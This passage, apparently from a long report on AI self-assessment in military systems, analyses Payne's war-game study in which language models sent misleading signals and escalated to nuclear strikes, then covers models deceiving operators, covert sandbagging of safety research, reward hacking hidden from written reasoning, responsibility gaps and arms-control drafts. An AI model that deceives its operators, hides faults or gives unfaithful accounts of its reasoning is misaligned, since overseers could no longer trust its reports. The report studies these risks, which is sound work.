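The searcher in these trials assumed every trail was real. A soldier who expects false trails will discount them, so the robot would have to predict the soldier's suspicion, and then the soldier's expectation of that prediction. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge this regress but did not test it. Their algorithm also doesn't check whether a false signal is lawful. If faking a surrender came closest to producing the desired belief, the software would choose it unless the designers had excluded it.

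### Payne's crisis simulation

Large language models can deceive without an algorithm designed for it. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, gave three models the means to mislead a rival and recorded their reasoning. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. The games lasted 329 turns in total and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

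Every turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assessed the crisis, its rival's honesty, and its own ability to forecast, judge credibility and reason about its own reasoning. In the forecast phase, it predicted the rival's next move and rated its confidence in that prediction. In the decision phase, it chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal, and explained how the action fitted its forecast.

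The models chose actions from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender (−95 points) to strategic nuclear war (1,000), with a tactical nuclear strike at 450. They saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers. Payne counted a signal and an action as matching if they were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
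| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

How closely Claude's actions matched its signals depended on the stakes. Below 200 points, they matched 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500, which covers nuclear demonstrations, threats and a first tactical strike, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced. Above 500, 60 per cent did. Payne concluded that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes a passage in which Claude explained that its rival probably expected restraint and that a dramatic escalation "exploits that miscalculation". Payne told Axios he was surprised by how easily the models grasped the potential of deception.

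The percentages probably exaggerate the contrast, because conventional options are close together on the ladder and nuclear ones are far apart. A model could announce military exercises (40), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still count as having matched its signal. But if it announced a nuclear demonstration (250) and then made a nuclear threat (350), the next option up, it would count as not having matched its signal.

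The breakdown by level also appears to group turns by what Claude did rather than by what it announced. Suppose a model always signals 350 but tosses a coin to decide whether to act at 80 or 725. If its turns were grouped by action, it would seem to bluff when the stakes were low and exceed its signals when they were high, although it had no strategy. Claude's overall figures show a real tendency to go further than it said, but a smaller one than the breakdown suggests.

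Accidents also complicate the record. To imitate the confusion of war, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. In Payne's most dramatic example of GPT-5.2 exploiting a reputation for restraint, the model both signalled and chose 725, but an accident raised the recorded action to 1,000.

It is also unclear how far a signal could mislead a rival about the move it accompanied. One appendix describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but according to another, rivals saw them only on the next turn, alongside the action. If the second account is right, a false signal could affect a model's reputation but couldn't hide its current move. Claude's written explanations are good evidence that it sometimes meant to deceive, but the figures are weaker evidence of how systematic or effective the deception was.

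### Knowing a bias and acting on it anyway

The models could describe their own biases and still act on them, which is the most important result for military self-models. In a game against itself, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and that its analytical approach could make it overconfident. On the same turn, it threatened a strategic nuclear attack. In a game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure and the threat to its regime might push it toward worst-case interpretations. Six turns later, it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes.

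Self-knowledge was no more useful when the fault was excessive caution. In a game without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms". It remained restrained, which lost it all four of its open-ended games against the other models. Under deadlines, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) points out that testing a model in a single scenario could therefore give a misleading picture of how cautious it is.

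One likely reason the self-assessments had so little effect is that nothing enforced them. The software passed the text of each reflection to the later phases, but the model could ignore it, whereas MIDCA's lower cycle can't ignore its monitor. An armed force that wants self-assessment to restrain a machine should therefore tie it to a binding rule, such as one that makes the machine hold fire when its assessed competence falls below a threshold.

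Escalating may not have been a mistake, though. In Payne's game, the side that acts higher on the escalation ladder gains territory in proportion to the gap, so a model that recognised it was underrating the danger could still improve its chances of winning by escalating. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found that a game's design can matter a great deal. Their AI players, which set their own goals and wrote their own moves, found ways out of a border crisis even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed only when that side also received the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and could not tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explained the difference from Payne's results.

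Payne also didn't report how well the self-assessments predicted performance, although the study was designed to allow it. The appendices give each model's average forecasting error (85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini) but don't compare these errors with the models' ratings of their own forecasting. The claim that the models knew themselves well therefore rests on quotations from a very large record. Payne published the full results, so other researchers could check whether a model forecast better on the turns when it rated its forecasting highly.

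Twenty-one games are also too few to establish much about any one model. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that when researchers gave eight models each prompt about nuclear escalation five times, the models answered the same way all five times on only 43 per cent of prompts, on average. A pattern from one game may disappear when the same models play it again. All three developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

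The role-play may also have encouraged deception. The briefing described one of the two leaders as "unpredictable" and "cunning", so Gemini was partly playing its assigned part when it wrote, in that role, that its unpredictability was deliberate. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended war games should for now be used to stress-test models that might influence decisions, and should not inform planning, doctrine or crisis response unless someone has made an auditable case that the system is safe for that use.

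Payne suggests that Claude's confidence in its own analysis encouraged it to take risks, but the experiment can't show this because every game included the self-assessment step. To test the idea, researchers would have to run the same games without the questions about the model's own abilities. They would also have to run them with equally long questions about something else, because extra reasoning on any subject could change a model's choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games. If removing the self-assessment lowered that to 75 per cent, researchers would need about 50 games of each version to have a good chance of detecting the change.

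### From the enemy to the operator

In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne argues that a model's capacity for deception matters in any high-stakes use, especially as models begin to advise human strategists. A machine that learns to deceive an enemy may also deceive its operator. Wagner and Arkin's test shows how this could happen, because it compares interests and has no rule about whose side the other party is on.

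A drone's goals usually match its operator's, so the test would rule out deception. But suppose the designers reward the drone only for destroying trucks, and the operator is about to cancel an attack. The drone's reward now depends on the operator's decision, and their interests conflict, so deception would be warranted under the test. Wagner and Arkin don't discuss this case, but they also consider deceiving people who aren't enemies. They suggest that a rescue robot might need to deceive a panicking victim, and that a care robot might need to deceive a trauma patient to gain cooperation.

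A drone that can deceive the enemy could fairly easily use the same skill on its own side. The simulated hider did better when it knew the searcher's sensors, and a drone may know exactly what its operator can see, because it supplies most of the operator's pictures and reports. But it would deceive its operator only if it pursued something that an honest report would put at risk, could choose what it reported, and had nothing in its design or training to stop it from treating its own side as it treats the enemy. Wagner and Arkin's small robot only knocked over markers and had no status reports to falsify. A language model that plans deceptions and also briefs the commander could mislead both sides, though this doesn't show that it would.

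Payne's games suggest what such a transfer might look like. Accidents caused unintended escalation in 18 of the 21 games. The software privately notified the affected model and prompted it to consider disclosing that the escalation was unintended, but no model ever told its rival. Silence may be a sensible tactic against an enemy, but a drone that was equally silent with its own headquarters would be concealing a fault.

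The games also provide some evidence that models can deceive an opponent without deceiving their own side. In its private reasoning, which the researcher could read, Claude openly explained how it was misleading its rival. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of the games included an operator, the researcher could not overrule the model during play, and the model had nothing to gain by deceiving anyone but its opponent.

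Evidence from training is mixed on whether a model taught to deceive the enemy would also deceive its own side. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice and sometimes acted deceptively when asked unrelated questions. This supports the fear that training a model in one kind of deceit can lead to others. But when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broader misbehaviour didn't appear. Deceiving an enemy on a commander's orders is more like this second case, because the person giving the instructions knows about the deception and wants it.

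The comparison is imperfect, because writing insecure code differs from sending a false radio message, and soldiers want their deception to harm someone. In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and its wider misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger. A military model might similarly misbehave towards its operator only when some feature of a real deception operation is present, and tests without that feature would not reveal the problem.

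An OpenAI model covertly did poor work on safety research, which suggests that a model can be dishonest even without deception training. An armed force could therefore give up useful deception of the enemy and still have a system that misled its own staff.

Defenders of military deception can reply that officers plan and control it. Officers choose whom to deceive, where and for how long, and they expect honest reports from the people who carry out the plan. Engineers can build the same separation between deception and reporting into a narrow machine. They can give it a short list of approved false signals, let it use them only within a plan that an officer has authorised, and have separate software write its status reports directly from its sensors. The deception software then has no access to the channel it would need to deceive the operator.

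Even that machine could mislead its own side by accident. If a drone broadcasts a false position to draw enemy fire, friendly units may receive the broadcast and go to the wrong place to support it. The drone would have to send them its real position over a protected link, which is hard to guarantee when the enemy is jamming.

The separation between deceiving the enemy and informing one's own side is weaker in a language model, because the same network can write both the message meant to fool the enemy and the summary meant for the commander. A headquarters could give the two jobs to different models and check the summaries against sensor logs, but rare falsehoods would still be hard to catch. Suppose a model writes 200 reports, four of them false. Staff who check 20 at random have about a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one false report, and checking 100 raises that to 94 per cent.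 These chances are lower if the model can recognise which reports staff will check.

Neither Wagner and Arkin's trials nor Payne's games isolate the effect of a self-model on deception. Researchers could give each model in Payne's game an operator who can overrule its moves, and train some of the models beforehand to deceive rivals. They would then run the games with and without the self-assessment step and count the false reports each operator received. They should count honest mistakes separately from lies, because a better self-model could make a machine's lies more convincing but would also help it report its faults correctly.

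## Who answers when the machine has assessed itself

A drone that misjudges its own competence can kill the wrong people, as can one that deliberately misreports it. The relatives of the dead will want to know who is responsible. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow have argued that perhaps no one is.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual largely determines who is responsible. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control of the machine and answers for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers. This scheme doesn't fit a machine that learns in use, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will learn.

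In one of Matthias's examples, a Mars rover in effect estimates its own competence. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how easy each crossing was, and uses both to predict how difficult similar ground will be. If the rover predicts an easy crossing and then falls into a hole, no command from the operator caused the fall. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover collected the misleading data itself. Matthias also didn't think a good average record would settle who is responsible. Even if we knew that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, we still wouldn't know who should answer for an error by one of them.

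*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the argument to war with the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. The programmers aren't to blame if they warned the buyer that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, or if it made choices they couldn't predict. The commander could answer for it as for an artillery shell that lands off target, but a shell doesn't choose where to land, and the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Sparrow believed a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, and concluded that such weapons are unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

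Human approval doesn't necessarily settle who is responsible. Sparrow described a fighter pilot who relies on software to label other aircraft as friend or foe. If a label is wrong, the pilot still makes the final decision, but has to trust the machine's information to make it. If the software also shows a confidence figure beside the label, the pilot has to decide whether to trust that too.

### Why a self-model doesn't make the machine responsible

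Sparrow also considered blaming the machine. In his view, blaming someone means treating them as fit for punishment, and punishment must make them suffer. If a machine's suffering could move people as a human being's does, its destruction in battle should trouble them as much as a soldier's death, so a machine fit for blame would also warrant moral concern. A self-model alone doesn't qualify a machine for either, because a confidence figure is only a number that other software reads. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, however, makes a case for punishing machines. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that a conscious self is a self-model that the system can't recognise as a model, and has called for a moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) includes a system's monitoring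 of how reliable its own perceptions are among 14 possible signs of consciousness. A drone's competence estimate might partly meet that description, but the paper doesn't treat any one sign as sufficient, and Metzinger's theory requires much more than a stored estimate.

### Replies to the gap

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, since the officer has consented. A general who had signed for 500 drones would also have a strong reason to ask how well calibrated they were. But the proposal works only if the officer is free to refuse, and a captain ordered to sign by a superior would not be free to do so.

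*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the premise, arguing that Sparrow's account is incoherent because the machine supposedly makes real decisions but can't be responsible for them. If a weapon only carries out decisions that people made earlier, those people remain responsible. Any gap is then a failure of institutions, which spread a decision among so many offices that nobody can later work out who made it.

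The law also holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do, and a court may make a manufacturer pay for a defective product. Either could compensate the victims, but Sparrow wanted someone who could justly be blamed, and compensation doesn't identify such a person.

A self-model matters to all these replies because it changes what people know. In Matthias's terms, a competence estimate is a page of the operating manual that the machine rewrites for each use. If the estimate is accurate, the operator regains some of the knowledge, and therefore some of the responsibility, that operators lose when machines learn. If it is wrong, the operator is following a defective manual, and by Matthias's rule the manufacturer should be held responsible, unless the machine learned the error in the field.

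### A drone that was 92 per cent sure

In a hypothetical case, a drone reports 92 per cent confidence that a vehicle on a rural road is a military truck. Its operator approves a strike, but the vehicle is a bus, and the missile kills 14 farm workers on board.

The deaths alone don't show that the estimate was wrong, because even a calibrated 92 per cent means eight errors in every 100 identifications. Investigators therefore look at 100 other vehicles on that road that the drone also rated at 92 per cent. Only 38 were military, so the estimate was far too high.

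The cause turns out to be the traffic. The developer trained the drone on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. With equal numbers, 92 per cent confidence means that the camera's evidence is 11.5 times as likely to come from a military truck as from a civilian vehicle (0.92 divided by 0.08). But on this road only one vehicle in 20 is military, so the odds before the drone looks are 1 to 19:

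odds after looking = (1 / 19) × 11.5 ≈ 0.61

This is a probability of about 38 per cent. The camera and the software that compared shapes worked properly, but the drone's estimate of its own position was wrong.

The operator had the figure and the image, and had watched buses go by all morning, but probably didn't know that the figure didn't account for the buses. Another pass from a different angle might have shown the windows. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of a 2026 strike on an Iranian school, sets out the rules that would apply. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they are in doubt about an object that civilians normally use, they must presume that it is civilian.

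Neither rule sets a percentage, so the law doesn't specify whether an 8 per cent chance of hitting a bus counts as doubt. The United States accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith, and the operator's belief may have been reasonable if instructors taught operators to approve anything above 90 per cent. A war crime generally requires intent and knowledge, which this operator lacked. American military law also punishes negligent dereliction of duty, but a prosecutor would have to identify a required check that the operator didn't make.

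The commander set the 90 per cent rule. If a unit carries out 25 strikes at 92 per cent confidence, it will hit two wrong targets on average even if the estimates are accurate, and it has an 88 per cent chance of hitting at least one. A commander who sets such a rule accepts that risk in advance, as with artillery. This commander could also have compared the drone's reports with other intelligence. If the drone counted 15 military trucks in a week when patrols saw five, something was wrong with its estimates.

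Commanders share the duty to verify targets. Command responsibility, the doctrine that superiors answer for crimes by their forces, is of limited help here because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and the operator committed none and a drone can't commit one. The doctrine also requires some degree of knowledge. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, it is enough that a military commander should have known of the crime. Civilian superiors must have known of it or consciously disregarded clear information about it, and Just Security describes this stricter test as the one for commanders. The United States hasn't joined the treaty, so dereliction of duty is again the more realistic charge.

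The tester had reported that the drone's confidence matched its success rate, which was true on a range with equal numbers of trucks and buses. Recalculating the result for other mixes of traffic would have exposed the problem without extra flights. Averages can hide weaknesses in real systems too. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 on the Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time overall, but less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The overall figure for human analysts was 84 per cent.

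The law requires little of individual testers. The duty to verify targets doesn't apply to them because they don't plan or decide on attacks. The offence of dereliction covers only uniformed personnel. A civilian tester might lose their job but would be unlikely to end up in court.

The developer knew the mix of vehicles in the training data from the start, and could have let units enter the local mix before each mission. Sparrow would let a developer transfer responsibility to the buyer by making a limitation clear, but a line about "balanced classes" on page 212 of the manual hardly makes this one clear. American courts give military suppliers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that contractors are not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned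 the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A developer that concealed the problem with the traffic mix would therefore risk losing this protection.

Foreign victims face a further obstacle because US courts can reject claims that arise from combat. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and relatives sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims on this ground in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

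The state is responsible under international law for unlawful acts by its armed forces, even if it can't identify a guilty individual. It must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Of the five parties, only the state could easily have compared the developer's training data, the tester's results and the commander's traffic reports. A state can pay compensation without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on the airliner.

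In the invented case, people knew every fact needed to correct the estimate, but no one person knew them all, which supports the view that the responsibility gap is a failure of institutions. Matthias's version of the gap would be harder to dismiss if the drone had changed its own estimate in the field, for example after a week of military convoys trained it to expect trucks. An armed force that allowed such changes could at least require a named officer to accept each one.

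### What a log can prove

Responsibility depends heavily on who knew what, and a log of self-assessments can show this. Suppose the drone detects that traffic on the road doesn't match its training data, and at 09:14 it warns headquarters that its confidence may be too high. An officer opens the message at 09:20, and the strike takes place at 11:02. Headquarters had 102 minutes to act after the officer opened the warning, so nobody there can plausibly claim the failure was unforeseeable.

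A log can also show how people used the figure. If the operator approved the strike four seconds after the figure appeared, they probably did so without much thought. Investigators could compare that time with the operator's other approvals and with those of the rest of the unit. If everyone took four seconds, training or workload is a more likely cause than one person's carelessness.

But the same figure can protect people who deserve blame. A commander accused of negligence can cite the 92 per cent as the reason for believing the target was military, which may make a careless decision look diligent. The crater experiment suggests that the confidence display may also have encouraged the carelessness.

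Developers are tempted instead to make the system warn too often, because a logged warning can shift blame to the operator. If a drone attaches a warning to four targets in five, operators will soon ignore the warnings, but the log will nearly always show that the operator was warned. Before treating a warning as proof of what the operator knew, an investigator should check how often the drone gave the same warning about targets that turned out to be military.

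### Explanations that don't match the cause

The drone might also log its reasons for identifying a truck: a canvas cover, high axles and no visible side windows. All three could be true of the bus, which had its blinds down. But these reasons don't include the assumption about traffic that made the figure too high, so an investigator who relied on them would recommend better cameras and miss the assumption.

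Language models write fuller explanations, but these often leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained a model in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

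A model's explanation can also describe a method it didn't use. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

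Developers have since replaced these models, but research from 2026 gives little reason to trust newer ones more. Walden (2026), in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, found that even when asked directly, models denied relying on hints that the experiments showed they had used. Lindsey's experiments with planted concepts are more encouraging, but the models' accounts were still unreliable.

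An investigator should therefore treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis and test it. If the explanation in the drone's log is that the canvas cover led to the identification, the investigator can edit the cover out of the recorded image and run the same software again. If the confidence stays at 92 per cent, the cover wasn't the reason. This test requires the armed force to keep the exact version of the software and all of the drone's input. Records of the calculation itself are safer evidence than explanations. If the software compared 92 with a threshold of 90 and logged the comparison as it ran, investigators can rely on that entry even if the 92 was wrong.

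### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. No public report suggests that a self-model was involved, but the strike raises similar questions about what people knew and what they expected software to check.

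The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, and after that it had a fence, its own entrances and brightly painted walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it military. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports.

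Press accounts differ on how much the software mattered. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. Bloomberg later reported, according to EconoTimes, that Maven had recommended the site as a target and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. According to CCTV, some had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. These accounts can all be true. People supplied the wrong label, the software passed it on, and some staff assumed the software was checking it.

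A version of Maven that estimated how reliable its own data were and held back doubtful targets would have had a simple self-model, but it might not have saved the school. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen recalls CNN's earlier report that military databases warned that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. If they are right, a better warning would have helped only if it was hard for commanders to bypass.

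The haste also had institutional causes. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to the Bloomberg investigation, and specialists in civilian harm didn't assess the site beforehand, partly because of staff cuts. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that doesn't settle who was responsible for the information the person relied on, which is the question Sparrow raised about the fighter pilot.

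Lawyers disagree about whether the strike was a war crime. On the early findings, Just Security judged that a mistake based on old data fell well short of one. It considered dereliction of duty a more suitable charge, if investigators could tie the failure to update the data to a specific person. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that American forces had deliberately targeted the school building and hadn't hit it by accident while attacking the base next door. But targeting the building deliberately doesn't by itself show that they knew it was a school.

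An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first investigative report in April, according to members of Congress whom Cohen cites. The Pentagon hadn't published the findings by 23 October. Until it does, the public can't check who saw the warnings about old intelligence, or who decided to go ahead despite them.

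## What arms control could limit and verify

The laws that apply to a strike like the one in Minab cover every kind of weapon. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed whether autonomous weapons need their own rules, and some proposed rules would limit what a machine may change about itself. The diplomats meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

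Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 decision to hold informal expert meetings. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2023 the member states told the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group was to draft possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding. It met formally for 30 days over three years and worked mostly from a draft by its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands. It adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

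### Machines that change and machines that check themselves

China made the most explicit objection to machines that change themselves. In a 2018 paper for the talks, it listed five features of the weapons it wanted to ban: lethality, full autonomy throughout a task, no way to stop the weapon once started, indiscriminate effects, and "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. In a 2022 paper, China used the same five features to describe unacceptable weapons, but accepted highly autonomous weapons that remain under human control, can be suspended at any time, and comply with the laws of war.

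A drone that learned on its own to stop convoys by collapsing bridges would show evolution in this sense, but one that refits its body model after losing a wingtip, as its engineers intended, would not. The test depends on what people expected, so a developer who warned that a drone might learn any tactic could argue that nothing it learned was unexpected. And if a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, one with an off switch would be exempt however much it learned.

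*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) criticised a definition of this kind, without naming China, for excluding most weapons that are in service or close to it. The paper proposes extra scrutiny for any system that helps decide on the use of force and relies on machine learning that carries risks such as drift after deployment. That would cover a drone whose estimate of its own competence is fixed as well as one that keeps learning, since both can fail in unfamiliar fog.

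In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This predictability test suits self-models better than China's test of whether a weapon evolves, because a neural network that never changes may still be too unpredictable to use, and a controller that adjusts four numbers within a tested range may be predictable enough.

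In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another is that these technologies should not be treated as persons. This matters for self-models because an officer who hears that a drone "knows its limits" may trust it as they would trust a cautious sergeant. Under the principles, a commander may take a drone's report of 92 per cent confidence into account but is still responsible for the decision.

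The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is more favourable to machines that learn. It is not legally binding, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though Russia and China had not. It calls on states to ensure, for example through monitoring, that self-learning systems have not lost critical safety features, and to adopt safeguards such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves. It closely follows the Pentagon's principle of governability and, like that principle, does not specify whether a person or the machine does the detecting.

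### The text of September 2026

The experts' report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained at the closing session that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. A drone with a fully autonomous mode would therefore meet the description even if its main purpose was reconnaissance.

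It is less clear which software counts as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new phrase is looser and that, in a network of sensors and computers, the components that make up the weapon may change from one attack to the next. Suppose a program at headquarters estimates the competence of 50 drones. The program might count as part of the weapon when a drone uses its estimate before firing, but not when it only draws a chart for staff, so a government could reasonably be unsure whether the program needed a legal review.

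The clause most relevant to self-models is in a December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which asked states to ensure that a weapon could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". These parameters presumably include the limits listed elsewhere in the draft on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. In September the chair told delegates that "material" now replaced vaguer terms such as "substantially" throughout the text, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). With either word, states could still disagree about whether the clause covers a drone that extends its permitted area by 300 metres.

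Türkiye, which makes armed drones, stated for the record that it understood the adopted clause to allow autonomous functions within parameters a person has already authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. On that reading, a damaged aircraft may freely update its body model, because how it flies is not part of its mission. Self-protection is more troubling, since a drone might "protect itself" by attacking a vehicle it had wrongly identified as an air-defence truck.

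The December draft did not mention predictability, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that some participants in a consultation wanted earlier language on it restored. By July the draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) noted with approval. In September the chair softened a related duty, so that states would have to ensure only that people could understand a system, rather than that they did understand it. The invented drone's developer could probably meet this weaker duty with the line about "balanced classes" on page 212 of the manual.

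The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To show why, it gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. A competence estimate would not help here, because a drone could correctly identify the bus with 99 per cent confidence and still have no information about who was now on board.

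The December draft does not require a weapon to detect its own faults. Under the closest provision, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can deactivate or destroy itself. A radio switch would be enough for the first option, and a timer for the second.

### Monitoring without self-modification

The Declaration encourages fault detection, while China's papers and the Geneva drafts restrict machines that change themselves. A machine can satisfy both aims if it monitors itself without modifying itself. For example, a drone can compare its predicted roll with its measured roll and report a growing gap without changing its controller. A competence estimate that engineers freeze before the drone enters service is also compatible with both aims.

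However, a report is useless if the radio link has failed, and the drone then has to respond on its own. One compromise would be to let a machine tighten its own limits but never loosen them. After detecting a fault, it could shrink its permitted area or stop attacking, and only a person could restore the original limits. Read literally, the December draft would forbid even this, because shrinking the radius from 10 kilometres to 2 is a significant change that the system makes by itself. Commanders could avoid the problem by authorising the smaller area in advance as a fallback.

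One drawback of the compromise is false alarms. If a monitor wrongly detects a fault in 5 per cent of flight hours, about 40 per cent of drones will have restricted themselves without a real fault after ten hours, and those without a link will stay restricted until they land. An enemy could also trigger the restriction deliberately. Stopping would also be unsafe for some weapons, such as a gun that defends a ship.

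A competence estimate that keeps learning is harder to accommodate. As described earlier, a few lucky identifications could lead such a drone to start attacking in fog, even though its confidence threshold, area and time limit had not changed. If "mission parameters" means only the limits the commander entered, the clause on self-modification doesn't apply. The December draft also asked states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets. This describes the case better, but the draft didn't specify whether a change the machine makes to itself counts as a modification.

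Monitoring a system that learns, as the Declaration proposes, is difficult because the system's normal patterns of activity change. A monitor such as the one BAE Systems built recognises patterns in a particular network, so if that network keeps learning, a fixed monitor may raise constant alarms or miss real faults. A monitor that also learns would itself need monitoring. The practical answer is to let the network change only within a range where testers have checked that the monitor still works.

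A language model that keeps notes between missions may change its behaviour even if engineers freeze all its weights. For example, a note that most vehicles on a certain road are military could turn a doubtful identification into a confident one. A rule against self-modification would have to cover such notes, and the phrase "real-time machine learning" may be too narrow to include them.

Separating monitoring from self-modification works well for body models and frozen competence estimates, but poorly for competence estimates that are updated in the field and for language models with a memory. Drafters most need precise wording for the latter two.

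### The decision of 21 November 2026

Support for a treaty grew quickly in 2026. During the group's March session, the number of states ready to negotiate from the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the September report did not reflect all the progress the experts had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations ahead of the review conference in November.

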